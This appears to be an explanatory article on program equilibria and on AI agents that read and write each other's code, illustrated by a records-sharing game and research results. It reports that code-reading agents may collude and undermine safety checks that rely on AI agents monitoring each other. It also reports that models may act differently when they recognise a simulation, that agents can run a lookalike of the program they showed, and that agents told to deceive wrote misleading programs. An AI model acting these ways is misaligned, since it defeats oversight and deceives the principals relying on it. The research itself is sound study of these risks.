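| 0.01 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Some agents can cooperate even when their developers chose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulation program and FairBot cooperate with each other. Both also cooperate with a version of PrudentBot modified slightly to allow for the simulation program's occasional unconditional cooperation. None of the three can cooperate with Tennenholtz's program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

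Simulation gets harder with three or more agents, because each run may start two more and the number of runs can grow without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many layers of simulation to run. Each simulated program receives a shortened list, so it stops sooner. Simulation with a shared list can support nearly every outcome that text comparison can, but without one it can't support some outcomes.

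### Which equilibrium?

Readable programs make it possible for both sides to keep, but they don't guarantee it, because two programs that always sell are still in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. In the records game, that minimum is 0.

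Many of these outcomes are lopsided. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates 60% of the time. Suppose A always keeps and B keeps with probability *x*. Then

A gets 4*x* − 6(1 − *x*) = 10*x* − 6

B gets 4*x* + 8(1 − *x*) = 8 − 4*x*.

If *x* is 0.7, A gets 1 and B gets 5.2. A's principal accepts this because B's program will sell every time if A submits anything else. If *x* is 0.6, A gets 0, so B can't set *x* any lower.

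The agents are then back to bargaining. If A submits a program that accepts only 4 each and B submits one that accepts only 5.2 for B, the programs are incompatible, so both agents sell and get 0.

Some evidence suggests that populations of programs can settle on good equilibria rather than bad ones. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight kinds of program playing a prisoner's dilemma. Programs that earned more became more common. When each program could read the other exactly, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium.

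They then gave the programs only partial information about each other. Each program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its partner was one it would choose to cooperate with. When the programs required 80% confidence, defection was the only equilibrium outcome if the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about which program they faced. At 48%, every simulated population cooperated. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs the researchers included, so they wouldn't apply to a real market.

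Duclaux and colleagues see this cooperation as a danger because some safety methods rely on AI agents to check one another, and agents that can read each other's decision procedures may collude instead. Sellers' agents could use the same programs to keep prices high without a contract or repeated dealings.

### Revealing private information on conditions

In the constructions so far, both sides know the payoffs. But A and B's earlier deal on an extension to 90 days fell through because B hid its true gain of 0.6 and A hid its true loss of 0.4.

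*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies programs that reveal private information only on certain conditions. For instance, A's program could reveal A's figure only if B's program will reveal B's and then accept the midpoint as the fee. The fee would then be 0.5, and each side would be 0.1 better off. If B's program would instead use A's figure to bargain for a fee that favors B, A's program would reveal nothing.

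Here too, each program's decision depends on the other's. Earlier solutions avoided this circularity by checking the other program's exact text, so they would reject a program that made the same decisions but was written differently. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead extend Oesterheld's simulation method and make sure that the programs finish even with more than two players.

Conditional disclosure controls who learns a figure and what they can do with it, but it doesn't ensure that the figure is true. B could still falsely claim that the extension is worth less than 0.6 unless A can check. The method therefore works better for facts that an agent can prove, such as a signed quote from a storage company, than for claims about how much the agent values confidentiality.

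### When the program is a language model

Even if B gave A every weight in its model, A still couldn't work out from them whether B will sell. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. FairBot wouldn't find the proof it needs about such an agent, so it would sell.

Simulation avoids this problem, because A can run B's model without understanding it. But A would need B's model, its instructions and all the information B will have when it decides. Few companies would give all this to a stranger. The method also assumes that a program can't tell whether it is in a simulation. Language models are often good at recognising tests, so B might keep the records in A's simulation and sell them in reality.

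Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that language models interpret. A prompt is easy to read, and A and B could agree to run both prompts on the same public model. A would still have to predict how the model would interpret B's prompt, and models don't always follow instructions.

B might also show A one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this can undo the whole benefit. If each side can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, then, leaving aside randomised choices of program, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In the records game, this means both agents sell, because if A's program keeps, B can swap in a lookalike that sells. A's program can't detect the difference and still keeps, so B gets 8.

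Attestation can help show which program is running, but A still needs an enforceable contract to deter B's principal from selling the records itself.

Openness can also help an opponent. Oesterheld told Filan that stock traders hide how their trading programs work because one trader's gain is usually another's loss. If A published its negotiating program, B could read the lowest offer A would accept. If A published its prompt, an attacker could look for wording that gets around it.

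Hiding the code may not fully protect A either, because an opponent can try to reconstruct it from A's behaviour. *RevengeBench* (2026) tests how much knowing an opponent's code helps. A language model writes programs to beat a fixed opponent over five rounds of 30 games each. The model receives the rules alone, a reconstruction of the opponent's code, or the real code.

### Models that read and write programs

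A and B could avoid the problem of unreadable weights if each wrote a short program in ordinary code and used it to make its decisions. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well language models read and write such programs.

The researchers tested how well models could read 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model had to predict from the code whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers removed comments and replaced revealing strategy names, and 84.2% of the time when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Reasoning step by step helped the weaker models a lot. It raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%.

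In the original records example, where only A's records are at risk, this would be accurate enough. If A starts with *p* at 0.5 and errs equally often in both directions, a reading of "B keeps" raises *p* to 0.88, well above the threshold of 0.6. However, an incompatible B would write its program to mislead A, whereas the test programs came from a public library for studying the game. The models were also less accurate on programs that use randomness, as Oesterheld's simulation program does.

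Models can also help prove things about programs. In about two months, agents built on Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked proof behind Duclaux and colleagues' results. That makes proof-based cooperation more plausible for short programs, but it doesn't help with a neural network's weights.

For the writing test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each pair did this ten times in a row, and each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and lose points when the other player takes a coin of their colour.

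The agents instructed to deceive tried most often to exploit weaknesses in the other program. They were also the only ones that regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead, according to GPT-4o's classification of the programs. But they didn't earn much more than their opponents. The agents that avoided deception mostly wrote defences, and they lost only moderate amounts to the others.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

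These results don't show that the agents cooperated because they could read each other's code. Each program played the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds, so it could reward cooperation and punish defection without reading any code. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first of the ten matches and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat. In a single exchange of records, A and B would have no earlier rounds to respond to.
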